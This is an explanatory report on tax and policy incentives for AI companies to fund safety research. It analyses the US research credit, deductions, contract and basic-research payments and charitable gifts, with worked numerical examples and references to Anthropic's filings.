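# Tax credits, disclosure rules and shareholder pressure as incentives for public AI companies to fund safety research

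## The spending at issue and why companies underprovide it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems spend part of their research budgets on safety research, which is meant to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they arrive at their outputs and protecting them from theft. The same companies also do capability research, which aims to make systems do more, or do it more cheaply, and leads fairly directly to products. Safety research often brings in no direct revenue. Economists have argued since about 1960 that profit-seeking companies do too little research when most of the benefit goes to others, which is partly why governments subsidise business research.

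A company becomes public, or listed, when its shares begin to trade on a stock exchange. Before it first sells shares to the public, it must give investors a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a registration statement called Form S-1. Once public, the company answers to people who bought its shares for a return, so it needs to justify spending that earns none.

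Four outside influences affect what a public AI company spends on safety. Governments can lower the cost of research through the tax system. Disclosure rules require a company to tell investors what is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would consider it when deciding how to invest or vote. These rules let outsiders see some safety spending and ask about it, but do not require the company to spend anything. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act loyally and carefully on behalf of the company and its shareholders. People sometimes read this duty as a ban on unprofitable spending, but courts generally leave informed, good-faith decisions to the board. The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also weigh a stated public purpose. Shareholders vote at the annual meeting on directors and on proposals from other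 shareholders, which usually do not bind the board.

### From the product to the public good

A refusal classifier is a program that screens users' requests or a model's answers and blocks dangerous content. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot wants such a filter and will pay more for a model that has one. For the developer, building one is ordinary product development that also makes the system safer.

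Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal computations represent. Their work may later give engineers tools to find faults that ordinary testing misses, and customers might pay for those tools. But nobody can say when that might happen, or whether the company that paid for the research would be the one to sell them.

Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers and users intend. If a company publishes a training method that does this, any developer, including its rivals, can use it immediately. The company may benefit from better models and from attracting good researchers, who like to work where they can publish, but most of the benefit goes to others.

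The classifier is closer to "core business" than the alignment paper because more of its benefit comes back to the company, and sooner. The difference is one of degree, and a project's position can change. If business customers begin to ask for evidence of what goes on inside a model, interpretability becomes a selling point, and if a company publishes the data behind its classifier, part of that benefit passes to its competitors. Company accounts usually report research and development as a single figure, so any finer split has to come from the companies themselves, as with Anthropic's measure of how much of its computing goes to safety.

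### The spillover argument

A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) gave the classic account of why spillovers hold research back. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* starts from the fact that research produces information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and then he has no need to pay for it. Anyone who buys it can pass it on at little cost, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

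Patents help only in part. Arrow imagined a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the discovery. So does another inventor who hears of it and tests chemically related metals, and so do the people who use whatever he finds. No workable patent law could trace all of these benefits and charge for them. Research is also risky, and insuring researchers against failure would make them work less hard to succeed. Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy will underinvest in research, and that the shortfall will grow as research becomes more basic, because the output of basic research serves only as an input to other research.

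Published alignment work fits this description closely. A company can raise its own return by keeping the results secret, but doing so reduces the benefit to everyone else. Arrow saw the same conflict in all basic research done for profit. He thought the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research, which is a different remedy from a tax credit.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, concluded that both papers relied too heavily on the idea of market failure. He argued that showing companies do something badly doesn't explain who does it well, and he pointed to universities' readiness to make their findings public. He had also come to doubt his early view of basic research as work done with no thought of application. His study of the transistor changed his mind. A device at Bell Laboratories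 worked, but not in the way its makers had predicted, and the effort to understand why led to new physics. Interpretability research similarly mixes basic and applied work, so a tax rule that subsidises only "basic" or only "non-commercial" research has to separate the interpretability work that qualifies from the work that doesn't.

### One project in numbers

Suppose an alignment project costs 10 and will return 30 to society, including 6 to the company. (These figures are invented, and the returns are in present value.) Society would gain 20, but the company would lose 4, so it does not fund the project.

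A subsidy of 4, or 40% of the cost, lets the company break even, and a slightly larger one makes the project profitable. Taxpayers pay 4, and people outside the company gain 24.

A tax deduction lowers the income on which a company pays tax, while a credit comes off the tax bill. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a deduction of 4 saves a company 0.84 and a credit of 4 saves it the full 4. American companies can already deduct domestic research costs in the year they incur them. In the example, this saves the company 2.10 in tax on the cost of 10, and the company later pays 1.26 in tax on the return of 6, so its loss falls from 4 to 3.16. An immediate deduction cannot turn a loss into a profit, because the government in effect bears 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the return.

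Under current law, a credit of 4 reduces the deductible cost by the same amount, to 6. The return of 6 then leaves no taxable profit, and the company breaks even. A 40% credit therefore still covers the shortfall after tax, provided that the company owes enough tax to use it.

Actual credits are much smaller. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, estimates that the American credit is worth 8.2% of the cost of an additional research project on average. For a project that costs 10, that is 0.82, so the alignment project, with its shortfall of 4, would still not go ahead. A credit of this size changes the decision only for projects that would otherwise return between 9.18 and 10. An interpretability project expected to return 9.5 would now go ahead. A refusal classifier expected to return 15 would have gone ahead anyway, but the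 company would still receive the credit. Economists call the part of subsidised spending that would not have happened without the subsidy "additionality", and for the classifier it is zero.

The same analysts at the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, also worked out what credit would be best for the economy. Their answer is 14% if research returns twice as much to society as to the company, and 21% if it returns four times as much. Even at a ratio of twenty they arrive at only 26.6%, which looks hard to square with a needed subsidy of 40% at a ratio of five. The explanation lies in their formula:

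k = 1 − (r/b + δ) / (r + δ)

Here k is the credit, r the return that investors require (about 6.8% a year in their figures), b the ratio of social to private return, and δ the rate at which research loses its value, 17.45% a year. However large b becomes, k cannot exceed r/(r + δ), or about 28%. The formula assumes that even the least profitable project a company takes on earns enough to cover its yearly loss of value, which means getting back at least 72 cents on the dollar. The alignment project gets back only 60 cents, so credits designed for research in general, even generous ones, are too small to cover its loss.

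Harvard's Belfer Center reached a similar view without algebra in *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021). It judged that a tax credit rarely determines whether long-term research makes business sense, and it criticized the American credit for covering research on better-targeted advertising. It also cited a Dutch study in which part of a research tax incentive went into higher wages for scientists. If few people can do alignment research, a subsidy of 4 may buy less than 4 of extra work, at least until more people train for it.

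### How large the spillovers are

Measuring spillovers is difficult because one company's research affects other companies in two opposite ways. It gives firms in related technologies ideas they can use, and it takes customers away from competitors. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two by locating each American firm in their data twice, once by the technology classes of its patents and once by the industries in which it made its sales. For every pair of firms they computed how far the patents overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added up the accumulated research of all other firms, giving more weight to close neighbours:

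spillover pool of firm i = Σ TECHᵢⱼ × Gⱼ (summed over all other firms j)

TECHᵢⱼ is the overlap between the two firms' patents, and Gⱼ is the other firm's stock of past research. A second sum, built the same way but based on sales, measures rivalry. If firms do better when the first sum grows, ideas are spilling over. Rivals are taking firms' business if growth in the second sum lowers those firms' market value.

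When a field looks promising, every firm in it does more research and becomes more valuable at the same time, which can be mistaken for a spillover. To avoid this error, Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter a firm's research spending for reasons largely unrelated to the promise of its field. They found that the benefit from the spread of ideas clearly outweighed the harm to rivals, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Smaller firms had smaller spillovers because they tend to work in technological niches. Large AI developers look more like the firms with large spillovers, because much of the software industry can use their methods.

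Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the exercise in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, using 1,985 firms and data through 2015. They put the return on additional research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm, a ratio of about four, up from three. When they applied the tax-based check, the link between spillovers and market value shrank by two-thirds, while the link with productivity persisted. The gap seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

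These studies cover patented technology of every kind and count mainly what other firms produce, so they mostly miss the value of preventing an accident, which doesn't show up in any firm's sales. Estimates by Matt Clancy, an economist who writes on innovation, give some idea of how much such accounting can leave out. In *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, he puts the average return on a dollar of research at about $5.50 if only gross domestic product is counted, and thinks $11 is reasonable once other benefits are given a dollar value. For safety research, the uncounted benefits could well be larger than the counted ones, though these studies don't measure them.

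Rivalry also bears on whether to subsidise all AI research or only safety research. When firms race to be first, part of the winner's profit comes from sales the losers would otherwise have made, and the Congressional Research Service notes that such races can lead firms as a group to spend too much. Capability research at competing AI developers plausibly involves more of this rivalry than alignment research does. This weakens the case for a general subsidy but does not settle it, because capability research also spreads useful ideas.

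### Large companies and basic science

Large companies once ran laboratories that did a good deal of science for its own sake. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, traced a retreat from such work between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over time. The value attributable to a firm's scientific research also fell, while the value of its patents stayed the same. They did not think greater secrecy was the main explanation, and found that science remained useful for invention. An earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), connected the change with globalization and with firms operating in fewer lines of business. Narrower firms have fewer places to use an unexpected discovery, so they capture less of its value, as the spillover argument would predict.

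Universities have taken over some of the work. But Arora, Belenzon, Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh argued in a later paper that universities and small firms cannot fully replace the corporate laboratory, which brought several disciplines together at the scale that hard technical problems required. Safety research on the largest models faces a similar difficulty because companies own most of these models and the computing power needed to study them.

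The data in the 2018 study end before the present AI companies existed, so they do not show whether those companies' heavy hiring of researchers has reversed the trend. An essay in Caixin (2019), a Chinese business publication, doubted that it had. It argued that machine-learning specialists had found quick gains in tasks such as designing auctions and advertising, and that these gains could temporarily hide how hard it is for a profit-making firm to manage long-term research. The AI industry has since built new markets of its own, which counts against part of that judgement. But the incentive the essay described, to favour work with an early payoff, still affects a safety team that competes with product teams for staff and compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models).

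### The commercial case for safety

A company may also have good reasons of its own to pay for safety. Business customers see safety as part of quality, since they do not want a model that leaks their records or that a stranger can manipulate into abusing their clients. Safer systems cause fewer lawsuits. After a serious accident, a developer can lose its reputation, and with it customers, staff and the patience of regulators. Even the Belfer Center, which wants new credits for research with a public purpose, acknowledges that companies gain from such research beyond near-term profit. To the extent that these motives work, a subsidy pays companies for what they would do anyway.

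They work best for harms that customers notice and courts can trace to a particular system, and less well for very large harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a project costing 10 cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would do damage of 3,000. The expected benefit to society is 30. If the company is worth 600, it can pay at most 600 in damages, so its own expected saving is 6. The figures are the same as for the alignment project, but the gap now comes from damage the company would never have to pay for rather than from ideas spilling over to others. Liability insurance may widen the gap because, as Arrow argued about fire insurance, people who are covered take less care.

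Commercial motives also discourage publication. A developer that sells its models as safer than its competitors' has a reason both to do safety research and to keep the results from those competitors. It will pay for classifiers and perhaps for a good deal of interpretability research, but it has much less reason to pay for a method that it then gives away.

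## The United States research credit applied to a company's own safety team

The research credit, which Congress created in 1981, is the main federal subsidy for business research. Section 41 of the tax code, which now contains the credit, doesn't mention AI safety, so a safety team has to qualify under the same rules as any other research team. Congress's revenue estimators expect the credit to cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of the money goes to big companies. In 2013, corporations with receipts of at least $250 million filed 14% of the claims and accounted for 85% of their value.

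### The four tests

*Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, a Treasury Department regulation in the eCFR, explains the four conditions a project must meet. First, its costs must be deductible as research. The cost of an AI developer's alignment researchers should meet this condition, since the deduction covers domestic research connected with the company's trade or business.

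The information the researchers seek must also be technological in nature, meaning they rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science to find it. They don't have to succeed or add to what specialists already know. The company only has to be unsure whether it can make something, how to make it or how best to design it.

The company must intend to use what it learns in a new or improved "business component". This term covers any product, process, software, technique, formula or invention that the company sells, leases or licenses, or uses in its own business. For an AI developer, it could be a chatbot or a training method used only inside the company.

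Finally, at least 80% of the research on that component must belong to a process of experimentation, in which researchers identify what they are uncertain about and evaluate alternatives. They must be trying to improve function, performance, reliability or quality rather than style or taste. In two of the regulation's examples, a company wants to spread incoming requests across its servers. Adopting a standard method does not count as experimentation, but designing and systematically testing several new algorithms after existing ones have failed does. In 1998 the government proposed a fixed sequence of four steps, which included recording the results and refining or discarding hypotheses, but the Treasury and the IRS, the federal tax agency, made the sequence optional after commentators objected.

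A company's reason for doing the research doesn't affect whether it qualifies for the credit. In another of the regulation's examples, a carmaker lowers a car's hood to meet government fuel-economy requirements and has to redesign the airflow beneath it. The work qualifies even though the government forced the change. A developer that makes a model harder to misuse because a regulator requires it could presumably claim the credit too.

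Because 85% of the carmaker's work is experimentation, which is above the 80% threshold, the carmaker can usually claim for the other 15% as well. This rule helps safety work that a company does as part of a larger model project. Suppose a company spends $900 million on training experiments for one model and $100 million on measuring how dangerous that model is. Even if the measurement team compares no alternatives, the company may be able to claim for the full $1 billion, as long as none of the work falls into an excluded category. The company could probably claim nothing for a separate team that made the same measurements without a particular product in mind.

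### Four safety projects

Red-teamers attack a model to find ways to make it do harm. When they do this before release, the business component is clearly the product, and resistance to attack is part of its reliability. If their results help engineers choose between training methods or filters, the work is experimentation and should qualify. Running a fixed set of tests on a finished model looks more like routine quality control, which the law excludes.

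Research on a component stops qualifying once the component is ready for commercial use or meets the company's own basic requirements, and the Treasury treats debugging as work that comes after that point. Patching a weakness in a released model therefore may not qualify unless the company can present the work as development of an improved version. Many AI developers could do this because they release new versions often. Drug companies have a clearer rule, which lets them claim the credit for trials of an approved drug if the trials concern a new use that needs its own approval from the Food and Drug Administration. AI developers have no equivalent rule for studying a released model, although some dangers become visible only after millions of people have used it.

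An interpretability team often works on a research model that the company will never sell. That model cannot be the business component, but a technique for inspecting models can be, if the company intends to use it on its products. Eligibility depends on intention rather than outcome, so a team that looked for a way to detect deception and found nothing would still qualify. Examining a model's internals out of scientific curiosity would not qualify. In practice, the distinction may depend mainly on what the team wrote down when it began.

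If an interpretability project is too broad to pass the tests as a whole, the company can apply them to successively smaller parts of it. The Treasury calls this the "shrinking-back rule" and illustrates it with a builder of motorcycle engines. The modified engine may fail the tests as a whole, but the builder can still claim for the new carburetor. Similarly, an interpretability team might claim for one detection tool.

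Software that a company writes for its own administration must meet a stricter standard. It must offer a substantial and measurable improvement, involve significant economic risk and have no commercial equivalent. This standard does not apply to tools for use in qualified research, so interpretability software is generally exempt. Security software might not be. The regulation in eCFR counts security services as administration, but its examples are video surveillance and the protection of physical assets from fire and theft. It is unclear whether this category includes a system that protects a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model.

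Published alignment theory is the hardest of these projects to judge. Publishing a method does not rule out the credit, because a company can give the method away and still use it in its own models. A paper that introduces a training method and compares it with others on the company's models should pass every test. But some alignment researchers write proofs or conceptual arguments about systems that nobody has built. Their employer cannot identify a product or technique that the work is meant for, and a proof does not obviously evaluate alternatives, even though the Treasury accepts modelling and simulation as forms of experimentation. Such work probably fails, even though the spillover argument for a subsidy is strongest here, because the work resembles the basic research that Arrow thought companies would neglect most.

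Research on AI's social effects does not qualify. A study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, or of how automation affects wages, relies on psychology or economics, and Section 41 separately excludes social science research. If the researchers first had to build new software to analyse millions of conversations without exposing anyone's identity, the company might claim the credit for developing the software, but not for the study.

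### Which costs count

The three kinds of in-house cost a company can count for a qualifying project are wages, supplies, and payments for the use of others' computers. Wages include the pay of people who directly supervise or support the researchers. They also include stock awards once these become taxable as wages, which matters at AI companies that pay researchers largely in shares.

Supplies are things that the research uses up. Chips that a company owns do not count, because they are equipment that it depreciates, or writes off as it wears out. The company can usually deduct their price at once, but it gets no research credit for them, even if its staff use them only for safety experiments. If it rents the same chips from a cloud provider for those experiments, the rent qualifies for the credit. A company that also rents similar machines to others, as Google and Microsoft do, can lose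 some or all of the credit for its rent.

Whether electricity qualifies is less settled. The Congressional Research Service lists rent and utilities for research facilities among the eligible costs, but Section 41 contains no such category. Treasury rules treat a building's ordinary electricity as overhead, with an exception for research that requires an extraordinary amount, such as work with lasers. A company that trains models in its own data centre could try to claim that exception.

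How a company obtains its compute therefore affects what it can claim. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays fees to cloud providers, rents data-centre capacity and leases equipment. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Anthropic cannot claim the part of that sum spent on serving customers, which is not research, or the rent for data-centre space, but it may be able to claim the cloud computing its researchers use. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta own far more of their hardware, so salaries probably make up a larger share of what they can claim.

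A company that pays an outside contractor, such as a red-teaming firm, can generally count 65% of the payment, though other rules apply to some payments to universities and research consortia. The research must also take place in the United States, so Alphabet earns no US credit for the safety researchers who work at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory.

### What an extra dollar earns

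Congress wanted the credit to reward increases in research. Guenther (2022), in *Federal Research Tax Credit*, accordingly describes two versions of it, both of which pay only on spending above a base amount. Companies claim more money through the alternative simplified credit, which they calculate as follows:

creditₜ = 14% × [Qₜ − ½ × (Qₜ₋₁ + Qₜ₋₂ + Qₜ₋₃) / 3]

Qₜ is the company's total qualified research expense in year t. The base amount is half the company's average qualified expense over the previous three years. A company with no qualified expenses in one or more of those years instead gets a credit of 6% of its current qualified expenses.

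An extra dollar of research adds 14 cents to this year's credit. It also raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, and therefore raises the base amount by a sixth of a dollar. The company loses 14% of that sixth, or 2.33 cents, each time:

14 − (3 × 2.33) = 7 cents

The gain comes before the losses, so the credit on an extra dollar of spending is worth slightly more than the difference between them. If investors require a return of 6.8% a year, as in the Congressional Research Service's model, the credit is worth 7.85 cents today. The Service therefore puts the effective rate of the alternative credit at about 8%, not 14%.

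The table applies the formula to a company that adds $100 million of safety research, either in one year or in every year from then on. It assumes all the spending qualifies, the company stays above its base amount, and it owes enough tax to use the credit.

| Year | Change in credit if the company adds $100 million once | Change in credit if it adds $100 million every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$14.0 million | +$14.0 million |
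| 2 | −$2.3 million | +$11.7 million |
| 3 | −$2.3 million | +$9.3 million |
| 4 | −$2.3 million | +$7.0 million |
| 5 and later | none | +$7.0 million a year |

The company earns a total of $7 million in credits on the one-time project. With the permanent increase, it earns $42 million on the first $400 million of added spending and $7 million on each $100 million after that.

The formula uses only the company's total qualified spending, Q, so moving $100 million from capability research to safety research does not change the credit if both qualify. If the company instead moves the money to alignment theory that does not qualify, Q falls by $100 million. The company then loses $14 million of credit in the first year and recovers only half of it over the next three. This small tax penalty makes the move harder for a manager to justify.

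Fast growth makes the credit larger but doesn't increase the reward for spending an extra dollar. If a company's qualified spending doubles every year, from $1 billion to $2 billion, $4 billion and then $8 billion, its average over the previous three years is $2.33 billion. Its base amount is therefore $1.17 billion and its credit is $957 million, or 12% of current spending. A company with constant spending gets 7%, but both companies earn about 7 cents on one more dollar.

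The other version, the regular credit, pays 20% of spending above a base amount that depends on past revenue. That base can't be less than half of current spending, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this minimum applies to nearly all firms. The credit therefore usually equals 10% of current spending, and an extra dollar earns 10 cents without reducing the credit in later years. This would give the fast-growing company a stronger reason to expand its research. But the regular credit would pay $800 million instead of $957 million, so the company would choose the alternative credit. The alternative credit is larger whenever current spending is more than 1.75 times the average of the previous three years.

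### The immediate deduction

From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Section 174A restored the immediate deduction for tax years beginning after 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). The deduction covers software development, and companies may still choose to spread domestic costs, according to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025). They must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

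For a profitable company that spends $100 million on safety researchers in the United States, the change brings forward a large tax saving. Under the old rule, the company had to spread the deduction over five years starting at the midpoint of the first year, so it could deduct only about $10 million that year and save $2.1 million in tax. Now it can deduct the full $100 million in the first year and save $21 million. The total saving over time is the same.

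The deduction also covers more work than the credit. Bradford Tax Institute's *Internal Revenue Code Section 174A* reproduces the definition of domestic research, which requires a connection with the company's business but not with a particular business component. A company can therefore deduct the cost of alignment theory that earns no credit. It can generally also deduct its social scientists' salaries as ordinary business expenses.

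The rule that a credit reduces the deductible cost comes from Section 280C. A company can instead keep the whole deduction and accept a smaller credit, as Morgan Lewis explains. Take the $100 million project in its first year, when it earns a credit of $14 million:

- With a reduced deduction, the company deducts $86 million and saves $18.06 million in tax. The full credit brings the total to $32.06 million.
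- With a reduced credit, the company deducts $100 million and saves $21 million. It gives up 21% of the credit and keeps $11.06 million, which again makes $32.06 million.

After this adjustment, the 7-cent credit on an extra dollar of research spending is worth about 5.5 cents. The adjustment did not apply from 2022 to 2024, when companies had to spread their deductions over several years. The Congressional Research Service calculates that when the adjustment returned, it cancelled about half of what companies would otherwise have gained from the immediate deduction.

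Even so, research is the most favoured investment in the federal tax code. The same analysts estimate that, without special treatment, taxes would take 27.2% of the return on research financed by shareholders. The immediate deduction lowers this rate to 7.8%, and the credit lowers it further to minus 30.3%, which is a subsidy. These rates are averages for corporate research in general, and the tax code doesn't treat safety research more generously.

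### Limits on using the credit

A company can't benefit from the research credit until it owes income tax. The credit is part of the general business credit, which can offset at most roughly three-quarters of a company's income tax. A company that owes $1 billion must still pay about $250 million, however much research it does.

Corporations whose reported profits average more than $1 billion a year also face a minimum tax, which Congress enacted in 2022, of 15% of those profits after certain adjustments. They can use the research credit against this tax too, up to about three-quarters of their ordinary and minimum tax combined. Accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research costs from profit immediately, so a new safety project lowers the profits subject to the minimum tax as well as ordinary taxable income.

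A company can carry unused credits back one year or forward up to 20 years, but they earn no interest. Suppose the company with the one-time $100 million project cannot use any credits for five years. The $14 million gain and the three later losses all change its stock of unused credits, for a net increase of $7 million. At a required return of 6.8%, this is worth $5.0 million when the company decides on the project, or $3.6 million if the wait is ten years. Section 280C can reduce both figures further.

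Anthropic has probably had to wait to use the credit. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which ended weeks before its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reached regulators on October 26. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, but it had operating losses of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025.

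Anthropic's net losses look much worse, at about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of that came from a rise in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. By the end of June, such changes accounted for $113.2 billion of its $132.9 billion accumulated deficit, according to the newsletter thezvi. These changes ordinarily do not reduce taxable income, so the losses Anthropic can use for tax purposes are probably far smaller than the headline figures. Its operating losses still suggest that it has had little income tax for research credits to offset.

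Congress lets start-ups use the credit against payroll tax instead of income tax. This option is worth at most $500,000 a year and ends when a company's annual receipts pass $5 million. Anthropic was already over that limit in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million.

Past losses can keep delaying the credit after a company becomes profitable, because they can offset up to 80% of its taxable income each year before its tax is calculated. If a company makes $10 billion and has enough past losses, it pays tax on only $2 billion. The tax is $420 million, and credits can remove about $315 million of it. The company whose research doubled every year earned $957 million in credits in one year, so in this position about two-thirds of them would remain unused.

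### What company accounts show

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report the research credit in the tax notes to their annual accounts, in a table that shows why their tax rate differs from the federal rate of 21%. Multiplying the credit's effect on the rate by pre-tax income gives its value in dollars. For a hypothetical company that earned $100 billion before tax, a credit that lowered the rate by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $1.5 billion. The reported figure combines every kind of qualifying research, from advertising software to chip design, so readers can't tell how much of the credit came from safety teams.

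Loss-making companies normally record unused credits as an asset, since the credits may reduce future tax. If they are unlikely to earn enough taxable profit to use the credits, they must cancel the asset with an entry called a valuation allowance. The credit for a new safety project then adds nothing to reported profit when the company earns it, which makes it less appealing to executives who expect investors to judge them on that figure.

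The latest IRS figures available to the Congressional Research Service break down 2014 claims by industry but not by the purpose of the research. Of the money claimed, 59% went to manufacturers and 17% to the information sector.

### Safety compared with capability research

The credit's eligibility rules slightly favour capability research over safety research. An engineer who compares training methods for the next commercial model meets all four conditions almost automatically. Safety researchers who work in much the same way also meet them, but a safety team is more likely to include people who study theory, social effects or models already on the market, and their work may not qualify.

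The difference in credit between safety and capability research is unlikely to decide which project goes ahead. Suppose a company rents its compute and spends $100 million on safety, of which $70 million goes to qualifying red-teaming and interpretability work and $30 million to theory and social research that does not qualify. At a present value of 7.85 cents per qualifying dollar, its credit is worth about $5.5 million. If it spent the $100 million on capability research that all qualified, the credit would be worth about $7.9 million, or $2.4 million more.

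A company that owns its chips can earn more credit for safety research than for capability research. Suppose a qualifying safety project costs $80 million in wages and $20 million in computing, while a capability project costs $20 million in wages and $80 million in computing. If only wages count toward the credit, the safety project earns $6.3 million and the capability project $1.6 million. The safety project earns more because it spends more on wages, and any other qualifying research with the same wage costs would earn the same credit.

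The credit probably affects how much research a company does more than how it divides its research budget. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the credit raises business research by between 8.6% and 34.3%, depending on how strongly companies respond to the cost of research. If a company spends 5% of its research budget on safety and expands all its research in proportion, 95 cents of every additional dollar goes to other research.

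## Paying universities, consortia and charities to do safety research

A company can pay others to work on alignment theory even if it has no product in mind for the work. The tax treatment depends on who receives the money and what the company expects in return. For example, a profitable company might spend $10 million on outside safety research, pay tax at 21% and claim the alternative simplified credit, which is worth about 7.85 cents in present value on each extra qualifying dollar.

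### Contracts and consortia

The most direct way for a company to fund outside safety research is to contract for it. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, lets the company count 65% of what it pays for contract research toward the credit, or $6.5 million of a $10 million contract. The work must pass the same tests as in-house research, so a mathematical proof that would be ineligible in-house is still ineligible if an outside mathematician writes it.

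The share rises to 75% if the company pays a qualified research consortium to do the work on behalf of the company and at least one unrelated company. The consortium must be a tax-exempt organisation that exists primarily to conduct scientific research, and it can't be a private foundation. An industry body that mainly makes grants to other researchers would probably fail this test. The higher share adds $1 million of qualifying expense, which is worth less than $80,000, so it gives rival developers little reason to set up a joint laboratory.

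### Basic research payments

Section 41(e) gives a separate credit to companies that pay universities and certain nonprofits to do basic research, which it defines as "original investigation for the advancement of scientific knowledge not having a specific commercial objective". This part of the research credit is the closest fit for safety research that earns no revenue. For example, a proof about systems that nobody has built could qualify here, though it would probably fail the tests for in-house research.

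The company must pay in cash under a written agreement, and a university or research nonprofit that receives the money must do the work itself. Foreign research and social science do not qualify, as with the ordinary credit. A nonprofit AI safety laboratory could be eligible if it is organised primarily to conduct scientific research and is not a private foundation.

The rate is 20%, but only on payments above a base amount with two parts. The first is roughly 1% of the company's average research spending in the early 1980s. The second is any drop since then, after inflation, in what the company gives universities for general purposes. For companies that did not exist at that time, including Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the base is at least half of the current year's payments.

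For one of these companies, the calculation on $10 million is:

- The half above the base earns 20%, or $1 million.
- The half below the base becomes contract research. If 65% of it counts, $3.25 million enters the ordinary credit formula and earns about $255,000.

Microsoft, founded in 1975, was small in the early 1980s, so its base is probably tiny. It could therefore earn close to $2 million on the same payment, an advantage unrelated to the research. A bill before the U.S. Congress (2015) would have replaced these base rules while still requiring cash and a written agreement, but the old rules remain in the tax code.

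Few companies seem to use the provision. The Congressional Research Service describes only the regular and alternative credits as widely used. Its figures for 2014 imply that corporations claimed about $12.3 billion under those two credits, nearly everything they claimed for research that year.

### Gifts and the 1% floor

A gift to a charity earns no research credit. The company can deduct it, but within limits that tightened in 2026. Quesenberry and Tucker (2025) explain in *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions* that a corporation can now deduct only the part of its gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income. An older rule caps the deduction at 10% of taxable income, and the new wording may have lowered the cap to 9%.

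For a company with taxable income of $2 billion, the floor is $20 million. If a $10 million safety grant is the company's only gift of the year, the company deducts nothing. If it already gives $20 million to other causes, it deducts the whole grant and saves $2.1 million. The largest technology companies need to give far more before a safety grant reduces their tax. A company with taxable income of $100 billion gets no deduction for its first $1 billion of gifts.

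The company can usually never deduct the amount below the floor. It can carry that amount forward, for up to five years, only if its total gifts exceed the 10% ceiling. Quesenberry and Tucker suggest making several years' worth of gifts in one year. A company with $2 billion of taxable income that gives only $10 million a year for five years never gets a deduction. If it instead puts $50 million into a charitable fund in one year and the fund spends the money gradually, the company deducts $30 million and saves $6.3 million in tax.

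The floor does not apply to a payment that is really a business expense. A payment qualifies only if it relates directly to the company's business and the company reasonably expects a financial return in proportion to it. Courts have decided this case by case. A textile mill could deduct its payment to the city's schools as a business expense because good schools would help it attract workers. But a court treated McDonnell Aircraft's contribution to a local university as a gift, although McDonnell had required the university to teach aeronautical engineering. An AI developer that funds a university course in alignment would be in much the same position as McDonnell. The more a project benefits the public rather than the company, the harder it is to avoid the floor.

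### What $10 million costs

After the Section 280C adjustment, each dollar of credit is worth 79 cents. If C is the present value of the credit in millions of dollars, the cost of a deductible payment is:

cost after tax = 10 − 2.1 − 0.79 × C

The table applies this to a profitable company founded after 1983 and includes in-house research for comparison. It assumes the company can deduct a basic research payment as a research cost. If the tax authorities treated the payment as a gift, the 1% floor could apply and the cost would be higher.

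| Route for $10 million | Present value of credit | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research | $785,000 | $7.28 million |
| Contract research | $510,000 | $7.50 million |
| Qualified research consortium | $589,000 | $7.43 million |
| Basic research payment | $1,255,000 | $6.91 million |
| Gift, if other gifts already exceed the floor | none | $7.90 million |
| Gift, if total gifts stay below the floor | none | $10.00 million |

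The basic research payment is the cheapest option for the company, which still bears more than two-thirds of the cost of research that it doesn't expect to lead to a product.

A company with no taxable income pays the full $10 million at first and gets any tax relief later. Research deductions add to the losses it carries forward, and unused credits last 20 years, but an unused gift deduction expires after five. The next table shows the present-value cost if the company can first use its relief after three or ten years, assuming a 6.8% required return and enough income by then to use everything at once.

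| Route for $10 million | Relief first usable after 3 years | Relief first usable after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| In-house research | $7.82 million | $8.63 million |
| Contract research | $7.98 million | $8.73 million |
| Qualified research consortium | $7.94 million | $8.70 million |
| Basic research payment | $7.48 million | $8.41 million |
| Gift, if other gifts exceed the floor when it is used | $8.28 million | $10.00 million |
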